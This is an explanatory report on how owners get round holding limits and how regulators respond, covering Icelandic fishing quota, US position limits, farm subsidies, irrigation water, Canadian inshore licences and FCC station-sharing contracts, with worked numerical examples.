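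The 2025 bill would have applied competition law's definition of control to the quota ceiling, so that a company's quota counted in full toward whoever actually controlled it. If a fishing company owned 20% or more of another without controlling it, part of the other's quota would also have been added to its own, in set proportions. The bill justified this on the grounds that quota has a measurable value, so the ceiling should take account of stakes of different sizes. Samkeppniseftirlitið supported both changes and expected the 20% rule to discourage fishing companies from buying minority stakes in one another.

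Brim and its largest shareholder, ÚR, show what the bill might have changed. At the end of 2023 ÚR owned 44.66% of Brim, which had held 11.34% of the quota that January. Under the majority rule, none of Brim's quota counts toward ÚR unless ÚR controls Brim. If the bill had counted a proportion equal to ÚR's stake, about 5.1 points would have counted toward ÚR, which could have held another 6.9% itself before reaching the ceiling. If officials had found that ÚR controlled Brim, all 11.34% would have counted and ÚR could have held only 0.66% itself. The finding on control would have mattered much more than the new 20% rule.

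By March 2025 the bill was before a parliamentary committee, which asked Samkeppniseftirlitið for its opinion. The change was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the authority urged parliament not to delay it further. Matís reports in its 2026 update that the proposal drew substantial criticism and has gone no further, so the majority rule was still in force six years after the 2020 draft.

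### One limit for associated companies

In California's carbon market, large emitters must hand in an allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and the state limits how many allowances a holder may keep at once. Companies that the state treats as associated share one holding limit. If the limit were 10 million allowances, four associated companies could together hold 10 million, not 40 million.

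This removes the benefit of creating new subsidiaries, but the state still has to decide how large a stake makes two companies associated. Companies linked by a stake just below that threshold each get a full limit, but a slightly larger stake makes them share one, even if one knows little or nothing about the other's trading.

### Excusing owners who act independently

US commodity markets combine a low ownership threshold with an exemption. Regulators cap the number of futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell a commodity at a set price on a later date) that one trader may hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) generally requires a trader to add up all positions that it controls or in which it has an ownership interest of 10% or more. The trader must also include the positions of anyone with whom it has an express or implied agreement to act together.

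A 10% ownership threshold can apply to an investor who plays no part in the trading. Markets Media's *Aggrieved Over Aggregation* reports that asset managers worried they might have to count an operating company's positions just because their funds owned 10% of it. Existing exemptions did not clearly help. One covers positions managed by an independent account controller, described in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) as someone who makes all the trading decisions without the client's day-to-day direction. The asset managers feared that a company's own trading staff would not qualify.

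The CFTC's 2016 rule exempts owners of this kind. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2016), an owner with 10% or more of a company need not add the company's positions to its own if the two trade independently. Among other conditions, neither may know the other's trading decisions, and each must use a separately developed trading system. The rule was meant to make common control of trading, rather than ownership, the main reason for combining positions.

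An owner cannot qualify simply by avoiding information about the company's activities, because the CFTC treats an owner as aware of them if it can in effect control the company or routinely has access to relevant information about it. CME Group's *Position Limits*, guidance from a company that runs futures exchanges, says that traders must also be able to show on request that they meet the conditions.

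A similar exemption could lower the parent's total in the invented fishing group from 17% to 13%. The 10-percent rule would no longer count Company B's 4% if B ran its boats and traded its quota without any influence from the parent. Company A would probably not qualify, because the parent and its chief executive own most of it. The 10-percent rule would then give the same total as the combined-stakes rule, without anyone having to choose a 50% threshold in advance.

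Independence is a good reason to excuse an owner from a cap meant to prevent market power, but a poor reason if the cap is meant to spread income, because a shareholder receives dividends whether or not it knows what the company is doing. Independence is also harder to verify than a percentage stake, which a regulator can read off a shareholder list. To find out whether two companies share trading decisions, the regulator has to examine how they work.

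### Where to set the threshold

A pension fund owned 14.20% of Brim in 2021. If Iceland had Alaska's 10-percent rule, all of Brim's quota would count as the fund's. At Brim's 2023 level of 11.34%, the fund would have to keep its stake below 10% in any other company with more than 0.66% of the quota, even if it never told a manager where to fish. The low threshold would deprive fishing companies of a source of capital, with little or no gain in competition.

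A high threshold has the opposite problem, because an owner can stay just below it and still have a great deal of income and influence. Suppose a company holds 12% of the quota itself and owns 49% of each of three others, which also hold 12% each. Under a majority rule, its total is 12%, but it has a claim on the earnings from 29.6% of the quota (12 + 3 × 5.88). If its stakes were 9%, just below Alaska's threshold, it would have a claim on the earnings from only 15.2%, and a 9% shareholder rarely decides how a company is run.

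Proportional attribution has no threshold below which a stake goes uncounted, but it requires exact information about every owner. Companies that hold crab quota must list their owners each year, down to individuals, with the percentage each one owns. In the pollock fishery, companies do not have to disclose their ownership structures to NMFS, although the 17.5% limit depends on finding every stake of 10% or more. A threshold rule requires less detail, but the regulator cannot enforce it without knowing about those stakes.

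Iceland's 2025 bill avoided the worst errors of each approach by counting controlled companies in full and large minority stakes in part. The 20% rule would not have applied to the pension fund, because the fund held only 14.20% and because the rule covered only stakes that one fishing company held in another. Companies would still have some incentive to stop at 19%, but a 19% stake in a company with 12% of the quota leaves only 2.3 points uncounted, compared with 5.9 points for a 49% stake under the present rule. A holder could also still evade the limit by moving quota to a company it secretly runs, if officials could not prove control.

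## Dividing a holding among partners, trusts and relatives: US farm subsidies and irrigation water

A farmer who has reached the limit on US crop subsidies can gain by taking on a partner who has a limit of her own, but not by setting up a second company that he owns alone, because whatever that company receives counts toward his personal limit. The limits on federal irrigation water have worked in much the same way since 1982. In both programmes, large holders have therefore looked for more people to share the holding with.

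### How a limit per person multiplies

The two main crop subsidies are Price Loss Coverage, which pays farmers when a crop's price falls below a level that Congress has set, and Agriculture Risk Coverage, which pays when revenue falls short. According to Tidgren (2026), in *USDA Issues New Payment Limitation and Eligibility Rules*, the 2025 budget law raised the limit to $155,000 per person a year, and inflation has since brought it to $164,000 for 2026. Peanuts have a separate limit of the same size. A general partnership gets one limit for each member:

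most a partnership can receive = limit × number of members

Until 2025, a limited liability company (LLC) got one payment limit however many members it had, as did an S corporation, a company whose owners pay the tax on its profits themselves. Some farms avoided this by forming a general partnership whose partners were companies, one for each farmer. According to NC State Extension's *Farm Organizations*, they no longer need the extra layer, because the budget law treats LLCs and S corporations like partnerships from 2026. In an example from RFD-TV's *USDA Rule Expands Payment Limits Across Farm Structures*, the most a four-member LLC can receive rises from $164,000 to $656,000. The change can bring much more money to farms that had not used the workaround, and it saves the others some legal fees.

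The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published the new rule on June 2, 2026, and a farm's structure on September 15 determined how USDA would treat it for the year. Farms therefore had 15 weeks to reorganise, whereas New England's control date for fishing permits left no time to do so.

The rule also applies when one entity owns another. In one of Tidgren's examples, an LLC belongs to two partnerships, one between Bob and his daughter and the other between Sue and her daughter. USDA ignores the partnerships and counts the four people, so the LLC can receive four limits. An ordinary corporation that owned part of the LLC would count as one member, however many shareholders it had.

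Suppose a farm's crops would earn $600,000 in Price Loss Coverage payments in 2026 if there were no limit. The farm has either one owner or four equal owners.

| How the farm is organised | Payment |
|---|---|
| One owner | $164,000 |
| Ordinary corporation with four owners | $164,000 |
| LLC with four members who all farm | $600,000 |
| The same LLC, but one member does no work | $450,000 |
| The same LLC, all four farm, and one also gets $50,000 from another farm | $564,000 |

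In an LLC with four equal members and $600,000 in payments, each member's share is $150,000, which is below the $164,000 limit. If one member doesn't qualify, the LLC loses that member's quarter. A member who also has a second farm, and receives $200,000 in total, is $36,000 over the limit. This method, called proportional attribution, makes shell companies useless for avoiding the limit as long as USDA knows who owns them. But a sole owner can still raise the farm's payment from $164,000 to $600,000 by bringing in three people who qualify.

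Adding members can also help a farm pass the income test. Anyone whose adjusted gross income averages more than $900,000 over three years is ineligible for most payments. This test used to apply to both an LLC and its members. From 2026 it applies only to the members, so an LLC with an income of $3.6 million can qualify if it has four equal members with no other income.

### Who counts as a farmer

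Every member must be "actively engaged in farming", which is the main safeguard against recruiting people in name only. Either the member or the business must contribute a significant amount of land, capital or equipment, and each member must personally contribute labour or management. The Farm Service Agency, which runs the programmes for USDA, adds in its guidance that a member's contribution must be regular, documentable and distinct from those of the other members.

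Labour is fairly easy to check, since someone who drives a combine during the harvest has to be on the farm. Management is much harder to check, because a partner who lives in another state can claim to have advised on seed purchases by telephone, and a reviewer has little way of telling whether the call took place or whether the advice mattered.

Landowners can qualify for subsidies on their own land without contributing labor or management. The 2026 rule extends this to members of an LLC that owns land, if they would receive the title when the LLC dissolves. An investor who does no work might therefore qualify.

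The 2026 rule also lets members count work for which the business pays them. This is reasonable for S corporations, whose working shareholders have to take a salary. But it could make a partner harder to distinguish from an employee given a small ownership stake so that the farm can claim another limit.

### The exemption for families

USDA tightened its management test in 2016, but only for partnerships and joint ventures that include people from outside the family. Normally only one member of such a business can qualify through management, or up to three if the farm is large and complex. These managers must put in at least 500 hours a year or a quarter of the farm's total management time, and keep records. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Actively Engaged in Farming (AEF) Requirement* (2016) describes how farm managers are treated in both family and nonfamily operations.

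A business made up entirely of relatives is exempt from the cap on managers. In a partnership of eight unrelated members who do no physical work, at most three can qualify, for a maximum of $492,000 at the 2026 limit. If all eight are related, they can all qualify, provided each makes a significant contribution, for a maximum of $1,312,000. In 2018 Congress widened the definition of family to include first cousins, nieces and nephews. Tidgren reports that the 2026 rule did not change the provisions on family members or management.

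Treating families differently makes sense because parents often hand over a farm gradually, and a daughter learning to run it may spend years making decisions with her father. A strict limit on managers would penalise them for a normal way of passing on a business. But the exemption depends on kinship, so a cousin can qualify without helping to run the farm. Requiring relatives to work a minimum number of hours would exclude that cousin while still protecting the daughter.

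### What the auditors found

In 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that general partnerships had received $2.7 billion, or 45% of all farm payments to entities, and that partnerships with more partners received more. It recommended that USDA define a significant management contribution in measurable terms. GAO also found that for about half of the farming operations it reviewed for 2001, local offices had not used their tools to check whether members were actively engaged in farming.

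Nine years later, about $5 billion a year still depended on the test, according to GAO's *Farm Programs* (2013). The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, which campaigns for tighter limits, reported that GAO had again found no measurable standard. The 2016 rule introduced one but exempted family businesses.

The largest farm payments for 2015 far exceeded the limit of $125,000 per person. GAO's *Farm Programs* (2018) found that USDA paid about $2.7 billion to 95,417 farming operations for that year, an average of roughly $28,000. The top 50 received an average of $884,495, and one received $3.7 million. That operation needed the combined limits of at least 30 members, or 15 if every member also reached the separate limit for peanuts. USDA generally made its highest payments to partnerships.

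These sums show that large farms receive many times the per-person limit, but they don't show how many of the members were farmers in name only. The campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that 25 operations received a total of $37 million in trade aid for 2019, an average of about $1.5 million each, and says that many of them exploited the active-engagement test. An operation with six working partners could have received $1.5 million legally, because the limit for most crops was $250,000 per person. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would need to know what each partner did.

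The top 50 operations received only about 1.6% of the subsidy money in 2015. Most farms were so far below a single payment limit that they had no reason to add members. The limit matters mainly to a small number of very large farms, which also have the most to gain from hiring a lawyer.

### From 160 to 960 acres of subsidised water

Under the Reclamation Act of 1902, the federal government supplied cheap irrigation water to farms in the West for up to 160 acres per owner. The Reclamation Reform Act of 1982 raised the limit to 960 acres, owned or leased. According to GAO's *Bureau of Reclamation*, the act also required farmers to pay the "full cost" of water for leased land above the limit. Owned land above the limit is "excess land", which cannot receive water until the owner sells it at a price approved by the Bureau of Reclamation, the agency that supplies the water.

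Congress wanted each farm to receive subsidised water for at most 960 acres. GAO's *Water Subsidies* (1989) found that the act applied the limit to "landholdings" instead of farms and did not address whether someone could operate several landholdings as one farm.

James Duffus, a director at GAO, told a Senate subcommittee in *Water Subsidies* (Duffus 1991) that one 12,345-acre cotton farm, which GAO called Alpha Farms, had become 15 landholdings through 18 partnerships, 24 corporations and 11 trusts involving four families. Two management companies ran all 15 landholdings, and the partners had a single operating loan. A 1,569-acre citrus and almond orchard had been divided into four, with each partnership agreeing to cover the others' mortgages if they defaulted.

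Nobody knows exactly how common this was, because GAO chose its cases to show how the arrangements worked. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Tighten Rules on Subsidized Water to Farms* reported that consultants had counted 1,400 western farms larger than 960 acres. A report identified only 120 of them as receiving subsidised water for land above the limit. Hal Candee of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found the figure of 120 hard to believe.

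### The Westhaven Trust

The J.G. Boswell Company was California's largest grower. In 1989 it sold 23,238 acres belonging to a subsidiary, the Boston Ranch Company, to the Westhaven Trust, whose beneficiaries were 326 of Boswell's salaried employees. GAO put the price at about $21 million.

Each employee's share averaged 71 acres, far below the 960-acre limit, and 25 owners would have been enough to bring each share of the ranch under it. However, a company established after October 1981 that benefits more than 25 people cannot receive any subsidised water. The act exempts trustees from the acreage limits and attributes a trust's land to its beneficiaries, as long as none of them exceeds their own limit. The same 326 people could therefore receive subsidised water for the whole ranch through a trust, but none through a new corporation.

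The land was farmed much as before. Duffus testified that the trust had bought all the land with one loan and financed each year's farming with another. The trustee made decisions for the entire ranch, and one of the trust's stated purposes was to operate it as a single farm under a management agreement. No employee owned a particular field. The government estimated that Boswell received more than $1 million a year in subsidies this way, or about $43 an acre.

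An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1989) defended the department's handling of such arrangements by saying it had to apply the law as written. The law did allow them, and in *Water Subsidies* (1990) GAO agreed that the act did not stop a trust from operating many landholdings as one farm. GAO asked Congress to amend the act.

The employees may also have benefited. Buyers of excess land pay a price that leaves out the value of the irrigation water, and after ten years they can sell at the full market price. A trust with 326 beneficiaries was better than one company for spreading the subsidy, but it did nothing to further Congress's other aim of breaking up large holdings into family-sized farms.

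### When a manager counts as a tenant

Leased land counts toward the tenant's 960 acres, but land that someone manages for a fee does not. The Bureau of Reclamation therefore has to decide whether a management contract is really a lease. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the contract is a lease if the manager takes on all or part of both the economic risk and the use or possession of the land. Officials judge this by who pays the operating expenses and who is entitled to the profits.

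According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Leases and Farm Operating Arrangements* (2013), a management contract is not a lease if the landholder bears all the risk and keeps the right to use and possess the land. The manager's fee must not depend on the harvest or on crop prices.

Suppose five neighbours each own 960 acres and hire the same manager. If he charges a flat $100 per acre, he earns $480,000 a year and leases none of the land, so all 4,800 acres can receive subsidised water. If he instead takes 10% of the crop and has possession of the land, the Bureau can treat him as the tenant of all 4,800 acres. He is then 3,840 acres over the 960-acre limit, and the water for those acres costs the full rate.

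In 1995 the Bureau of Reclamation proposed a stricter test, which would have treated a contract as a lease if it gave the manager possession. Risk would have counted only as evidence of possession. The Bureau's *Acreage Limitation and Water Conservation* (1996) dropped this proposal and made risk a separate requirement again. A manager who makes every decision on the farm can therefore avoid being a tenant by taking a fixed fee.

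The economic-risk test is reasonably good at identifying leases that go by another name, because someone who gains from a good harvest and loses from a bad one is farming on his own account, whatever the contract calls him. But it does little to stop large farms from dividing their land on paper. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Information Requirements for Certain Farm Operations in Excess of 960 Acres* (2000) reports that the large trusts the Bureau reviewed either leased out their land or had management contracts that were not leases. This finding is equally consistent with trusts acting in good faith and with trusts whose lawyers drafted the contracts to pass the test.

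The Bureau also had trouble finding the managers it needed to examine. It relied on landholders to name them, and the same person could appear on different forms as J. Smith, Johnny Smith or Smith Enterprises.

### New rules for former owners

In 1996 the government settled a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council and agreed to re-examine large trusts. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Information Requirements for Certain Farm Operations In Excess of 960 Acres* (1998) illustrated the problem with a hypothetical landowner who has 5,000 acres. He sells the 4,040 acres above his limit to a trust with ten beneficiaries, and the trust hires him to farm them. He still farms all 5,000 acres with subsidised water. The Bureau admitted that such arrangements were "in literal conformance with existing regulations".

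A rule that took effect for the 2001 season requires anyone who manages more than 960 acres for trusts or companies to report it to the Bureau, which expected fewer than 200 managers to file. The rule also requires a trust or company to pay the full rate for water on any land managed by a former owner who had to sell it as excess, so a trust like Westhaven could keep the subsidy only by hiring a different manager.

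The second change dealt with Boswell's method directly, because it applied whether or not the former owner bore any risk, but it did not limit the size of the farm. A trust could still hire an unrelated company to run 23,000 acres for a flat fee. The Bureau expected the rule to save no water, since landholders would probably adjust. Both provisions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of this part* (2000) in February 2026.

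Some commenters on the draft wanted a general ban on any "scheme or device" for evading the limit, similar to the European Union's rule against artificial arrangements in farm subsidies. Others feared a ban would cause trouble for farmers acting in good faith, and the Bureau decided the ban was unnecessary. One commenter argued that ageing farmers use trusts to keep a small family farm together after they die. The Bureau replied that owners of excess land had to give up their whole interest in it, and that Congress had made no exception for estate planning.

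That answer is convincing for land above the limit but less convincing as a general view of family trusts, because a trust that leaves 1,800 acres to two children who will each farm half is consistent with what Congress intended.

### Telling a real partner from a paper one

In his 1991 testimony, Duffus compared four bills that would have tightened the water limit. He applied each bill to five farms, including Alpha Farms, the orchard and Westhaven.

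| Bill | How it would identify a single farm | Farms that might keep subsidised water above 960 acres |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 429 | Signs of joint operation, excluding shared loans and arm's-length deals between relatives | 3 of 5 |
| S. 1501 | The same party owns or leases more than 50% of two or more tracts, with an exemption for active farmers | 4 of 5 |
| Bureau of Reclamation's draft | Whoever plays the largest part in decisions and work | 3 of 5 |
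| Senator Bradley's draft | Signs of joint operation, with trusts treated like companies | None |

The S. 1501 exemption covered anyone who spent 500 hours a year on the farm, and 25 such farmers could have pooled 24,000 acres. An hours test can show that partners actually work on the farm, but not that their farms are separate. It therefore suits crop payments, which are meant for people who farm, better than a water limit meant to keep farms small.

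The Bureau's own draft was hard to apply to Alpha Farms, where four people made the decisions for nine of the landholdings and it was unclear which of them decided most. H.R. 429 would have worked poorly for the orchard, because the bill ignored the shared loan and the promise to cover one another's mortgages. These were two of the best pieces of evidence of a single operation, since neighbours may share a tractor but rarely pledge their land for each other's debts.

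Shared equipment alone is not enough to show that two holdings are a single farm, although GAO included shared equipment and labour in its list of 11 warning signs and thought that even one sign could indicate a single farm. A father and daughter might share machinery, a lender and some decisions for years before she takes over. It is more useful to ask whether she works on the farm, loses money in a bad year, and could take her land and farm it herself. A Westhaven employee could not have farmed his land separately, because he owned a percentage of the whole ranch rather than a specific part of it.

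Even these questions don't settle every case in advance. A family that GAO called the Epsilons put 3,116 acres into a trust, partly so that they could one day farm all of it together without paying the full rate. The trust documents already allowed them to exceed the intended limit, but in 1987 they farmed less than 960 acres. The Bureau could only have found out if they later exceeded the limit by checking again. It now has to audit farming operations of more than 960 acres at least once every five years.

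## Contracts that move the benefit and leave the title: leases, loans and service agreements

With a few old exceptions, a fish-processing company in Atlantic Canada cannot hold an inshore fishing licence, because the government reserves these licences for people who fish. From 2003, two processors nevertheless used contracts to pay for and direct the fishing under licences in the name of Kirby Elson, a fisherman in Labrador. A rule that adds up ownership stakes would not have covered this arrangement, because a contract can give a company control without any stake.

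### What each contract transfers

The table shows who holds each component of ownership under six common contracts. "Owner" means the person named on the register, who keeps the title in every case.

| Contract | Use | Income | Power to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year lease of quota | Tenant | Tenant, after paying rent | Owner |
| Loan secured on a licence | Owner, until a default | Owner, after repayments | Owner, until a default |
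| Supply agreement | Owner, though the buyer may choose where boats land | Owner, at the agreed price | Owner |
| Management for a flat fee | Manager | Owner, after the fee | Owner |
| Purchase option | Owner | Owner | Owner, subject to the option |
| Trust agreement | Beneficiary | Beneficiary | Beneficiary |

A trust agreement transfers everything except the title at once, but a company can gain nearly as much by combining the other contracts. Suppose a processor lends a young fisherman with no savings the money to buy a licence. The loan gives it a claim on his income, and a supply agreement obliges him to sell it everything he catches. The processor also provides a boat and crew, and its manager decides when and where they fish. The fisherman keeps the title but promises not to transfer the licence without the processor's consent.

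*Strengthening the Inshore Regulations*, a Fisheries and Oceans Canada discussion paper for a review that began in 2026, says the department examines a licence holder's agreements separately and then together. The department checks whether they take away the holder's right to make decisions or the money from the catch. Loans, supply contracts and hired crews are all normal in fishing, so an official who read each contract only on its own might miss their combined effect.

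### Licences for people who fish

Under Canada's fleet separation policy, introduced in 1979, the government stopped issuing corporations new licences for boats under 65 feet. The owner-operator policy required licence holders to fish in person and limited each holder to one licence per species. A processor with trust agreements covering 20 crab licences could avoid this cap, while the register showed 20 fishermen with one licence each.

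A Canadian fishing licence expires every year, and the law does not let its holder sell it. In practice, a holder who wants to sell asks the minister to reissue the licence to the buyer. A processor that controls this request therefore controls the sale and decides who fishes next.

*Elson v. Attorney General of Canada* (Webb, 2019), a Federal Court of Appeal judgment, describes how corporations got round fleet separation. An individual acquired the licence and signed an agreement to hold it in trust for the corporation, as its nominee. The government and the courts call such contracts "controlling agreements".

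The agreements also affected people who hadn't signed them. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Atlantic Fisheries Regulations, 1985* (2020), which sets out the later rules and the government's reasons for them, reports concerns that wealthy third parties were lending or giving money to harvesters in exchange for the benefit of their licences. This pushed up the price of fishing businesses, and independent newcomers were sometimes outbid. The government also wanted the money from inshore landings, about C$1.7 billion in 2017, to stay in coastal communities.

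### The 2007 policy

In April 2007 the fisheries minister introduced a policy titled *Preserving the Independence of the Inshore Fleet in Canada's Atlantic Fisheries*. It defined a controlling agreement as one that lets someone else control or influence the licence holder's decision to ask for a transfer. Anyone with such an agreement had seven years, until April 12, 2014, to end or amend it. After that, the department would not renew the licence.

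The definition named only the power to sell. Under that wording, a contract could give a processor the whole catch and most of the income, as long as the fisherman remained free to request a transfer. The department read the policy more broadly, reasoning that someone who had signed away the income from a licence probably could not sell the licence freely.

Licence holders had to declare whether they had a controlling agreement, and in the first round 737 in eastern Canada said they did, according to the Federal Court's *Elson v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2017). By April 25, 2014, only 46 were still in one. However, the first figure relies on what licence holders declared, and ending an agreement on paper does not always end the relationship. The Canada Gazette notice says that processors and buyers kept making agreements to secure access to fish, and that some of these agreements were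 designed to exploit the policy's flexibility.

Enforcement was also slow. A licence holder who lost a ruling could appeal and keep fishing during the appeal. In July 2015 the harvesters' union FFAW complained that the government had not vigorously enforced the policy (*Federal government promises to strengthen inshore fleets in Atlantic Canada*, 2015).

### Elson's agreement

Elson had fished for more than 50 years. The Federal Court set out the main terms of his agreement with two processors, Labrador Sea Products and Quinlan Brothers. The processors gave him the money for licences and provided a vessel, insurance, maintenance and a crew. In return, he landed and sold all his fish as they directed and agreed not to apply to transfer his licence without their consent. If he died, his estate had to transfer the licences and the business to whomever the processors chose. His wife was a party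 to the agreement for that purpose.

The agreement therefore gave the processors use, income and a power to sell that would have continued after Elson's death. The judge called him "a place holder only".

The public version of the agreement does not show what anyone earned, so the following figures are invented. A licence and boat cost C$1 million, and the boat lands C$500,000 of crab a year. In the first column, a processor pays for everything and gives the fisherman a fixed wage. In the second, the fisherman borrows the full price from a bank at 6% over 15 years.

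| One year | Processor controls the licence | Fisherman borrows from a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of crab | C$500,000 | C$500,000 |
| Crew, fuel, insurance and upkeep | C$250,000 | C$250,000 |
| Loan payments | None | C$103,000 |
| Left for the fisherman | C$60,000 | C$147,000 |
| Left for the processor | C$190,000 | None |

The fisherman gives up C$87,000 a year by working for the processor. He also gives up any increase in the licence's value, because the processor decides who gets it next and can charge that person for it.

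In a bad year he may benefit from the arrangement. Suppose the catch is worth only C$250,000 and the cost of fishing falls to C$200,000. The independent fisherman is C$53,000 short of covering his loan payments. The fisherman in the arrangement still gets his C$60,000, and the processor loses C$10,000. Under the economic-risk test that the US government uses for irrigated farmland, the processor is running the business.

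Elson's lawyer argued much the same thing. He said that without the processors, Elson would have no vessel, crew or capital, and that Labrador had practically only one processor to sell to, which could pay Elson less. Under cross-examination, Elson admitted that he had not looked into any other way of financing his business between 2007 and 2015, although he said he could not afford a bank loan. He also confirmed that a provincial panel sets the price of crab, so a buyer could not have paid him less.

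Because the price of crab is fixed in that province, a processor cannot profit by underpaying for it. The processor can still take its profit as interest, boat rent or service fees, or pay a wage as in the example. A regulator should look at these payments, since checking the price of the crab would not reveal the arrangement.

Elson also argued that the policy regulated contracts, which are a provincial matter in Canada. The Federal Court ruled that the national government may manage fisheries for social and economic reasons, including to influence who benefits from a licence. It dismissed his case in 2017, and he lost his appeal in 2019. Before he went to court, the processors had helped him ask the minister for an exemption. They had also told him to write to the department that he was working on a way out of the agreement, although he had not tried to end it.

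### From policy to law

Parliament amended the Fisheries Act in 2019, and new regulations followed. Since April 1, 2021, most inshore licence holders may not transfer the "use or control of the rights or privileges" that come with a licence. These rights include deciding how to fish, owning the catch, deciding who benefits from it, and requesting a transfer of the licence. The ban covers use and income as well as the power to sell, which was all the 2007 definition covered.

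The regulations also made it an offence for a third party to use or control someone else's licence. Under the policy, the department had been able to act only against the fisherman, who usually had less money and less choice than the processor. The minister can no longer make exceptions, because the regulations forbid issuing a licence to anyone who has transferred control of it. If the department refuses a licence on this ground, the holder has 12 months to fix the problem or can never hold that licence again.

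The government changed its mind twice about whom the ban should cover. Its first proposal, in 2018, applied to transfers to anyone. Accountants and lawyers pointed out that this would affect fishermen who ran their boats through family companies for tax reasons, so a 2019 draft banned transfers only to processors and buyers. Harvesters' groups objected that other outsiders could still take control, and the government agreed that speculators or foreign investors might try. The final version again covered transfers to anyone, with a list of exceptions. This was the better choice, since a processor could have avoided the narrower ban by working through an investment company.

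The government kept the old exemptions. It counted 182 exempt licences and about 700 with partial exceptions, many of which end when the licence passes to someone new.

### What reviews have found since 2021

Nearly 10,000 licence holders are subject to the new rules and declare each year that they comply. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reviews some of them when it issues a licence, some at random, and some because something looks wrong. Its *Inshore regulations* reports that harvesters answered 5,054 review questionnaires between April 2021 and March 2026. The department asked for more information 2,401 times, and licence holders revised their arrangements in 382 cases.

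There was about one revision for every ten questionnaires, excluding the first year, for which the department has no revision figure. The rate rose from 9% in the year to March 2023 to 13% in the year to March 2026. The rise could mean that more harvesters are signing bad contracts or that officials have become better at spotting them. These figures do not show that a tenth of the whole fleet breaks the rules, because the department picks some of its reviews on suspicion.

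Everyone reviewed so far has either qualified or changed the arrangement to comply. A licence holder who only has to rewrite a contract if it fails review risks little by first trying one that may break the rules. The same is true of a holder who only has to sell any quota above the limit.

In July 2026 the minister tightened the procedure. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Strengthening protections for Canadian independent harvesters and coastal communities* (2026), applicants for a transfer must now have final agreements in place before they apply, and they get 30 days to answer questions or fix problems. If the agreements still break the rules, a new entrant must wait 12 months to reapply. That makes it riskier to submit harsh terms and soften them only when officials object. But the wait mainly hurts the young fisherman who loses a season, rather than the lender who wrote the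 contract.

### Television stations run by a competitor

US broadcasters have used service contracts in a similar way. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many television stations one company may own in a local market and how much of the national audience its stations may reach. A company that has reached a limit can have a separate firm hold the licence for another station and then sign three contracts with that firm. Under a joint sales agreement, the company sells the station's advertising. Under a shared services agreement, it supplies resources such as studios, engineers and news. The third contract is an option to buy the station later.

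Suppose such a station sells $10 million of advertising a year. The company keeps 30% as commission and charges $5 million for services, so the licence holder has $2 million left for programmes, its own staff and its debts. If the option price is fixed, the company also gets any increase in the station's value.

In 2014 the FCC decided that if a company sold more than 15% of the weekly advertising time of another station in its market, that station would count toward the company's ownership limit. A court struck the rule down in 2016, and the FCC brought it back later that year, then repealed it in 2017. The same court undid the repeal in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2021. The rule covered advertising sales but not shared services, so even while it was in force, a company could sell less of a station's advertising time and charge the station more for services.

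The best-known pair of this kind is Nexstar, a large owner of local stations, and Mission Broadcasting, whose stations Nexstar helps to run. In March 2024 the FCC proposed fining Nexstar $1.2 million and Mission about $612,000. It alleged that Nexstar controlled WPIX, a New York station that Mission owned on paper. Counting WPIX would have put Nexstar over the national limit. A proposed fine is only an accusation, but it shows that the FCC can still find control based on a contract it does not count automatically.

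### Why regulators allow some of these contracts

Banning every contract that moves part of a licence would stop a lot of useful business. Regulators therefore create safe harbours, types of contract that the rules permit in advance.

Leasing is the easiest to defend, because it moves quota from people who are not using it to people who will. Canada lets licence holders transfer quota or gear to one another with the minister's permission, as long as both are eligible. The danger is that an owner stops fishing and lives on the rent. In its discussion paper, the department asks whether someone who transfers all their quota every season and never fishes should count as having given up control.

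A licence is often the most valuable thing a fisherman has, but few lenders would accept it as collateral if they could never collect on it. The regulations let a bank or other recognised lender take over the use and control of a licence after a default, on the grounds that banks want their money back and have no interest in fishing. A processor, a relative or another fisherman may also lend against a licence, but if the borrower defaults, these lenders may only recommend the next licence holder or have quota moved to another eligible harvester to recover the debt. They can't fish the licence or put their own captain on the boat.

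This distinction is sensible because it gives each lender enough power to recover a debt and keeps the lenders most likely to want the resource from using it.

Small holders also need ways to share income and raise capital. A fisherman may run the business through a family company if he owns all the voting shares and is the only director. His relatives can own non-voting shares, which give them income but no say over the licence. The definition of family covers parents, siblings, children and some other close relatives. It excludes cousins, who count as family under US farm-subsidy rules. The department is considering a wider definition because many people learn to fish from an uncle or cousin.

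### How lenders stretch the safe harbours

The exception for lenders is based on the assumption that a borrower in default has failed to pay, but a contract can define default in other ways. Suppose a fisherman's loan from a processor requires him to sell only to that processor. If he sells one load of crab to a rival, he is in default even if he has never missed a payment. The processor can then call in the loan and recommend a new licence holder it prefers. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports that some lenders have triggered default clauses to do this.

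A fisherman who knows he could lose his licence over one sale will probably sell wherever the lender wants, so the lender may never have to act on the threat. Until he defaults, the register and the payment record both show an independent fisherman with a loan in good standing.

A processor can also impose terms on a fisherman by guaranteeing a bank loan. Banks sometimes want a guarantor for a borrower with little credit or experience, and a processor may agree to be one only if the fisherman uses its services and sells to it exclusively. The 2007 policy exempted bank loans only if no guarantor could influence the decision to transfer the licence, but the exemption did not depend on whether the guarantor controlled the catch.

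Some newcomers take a "turn-key" business, in which someone else provides the licence, boat, gear and crew. The department says they may end up more like employees than business owners. Their lawyers may not be much help, because lenders sometimes pay the professionals who advise borrowers.

The discussion paper suggests several limits, one of which would treat a loan as a transfer of control if its payments take 60% of revenue. In the invented example, payments on the bank loan take about 21% of revenue in a normal year and 41% in the bad one, so the loan would not count as a transfer. Payments of 60% would come to C$300,000 a year, but the boat has only C$250,000 left after the costs of fishing, so the borrower could never keep up. The limit would therefore apply to loans that make sense only if the lender expects to end up with the licence.

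It would miss a small loan with a strict supply clause. To address such loans, the department suggests either banning agreements that link default to supply or no longer letting processors and other private lenders name the next licence holder. The first option seems better targeted. A lender that may collect only when the borrower fails to pay has much less control over where he sells his fish, but still keeps its security. The second option would also affect a father who lends his daughter the price of a boat, although the department is considering separate rules for relatives.

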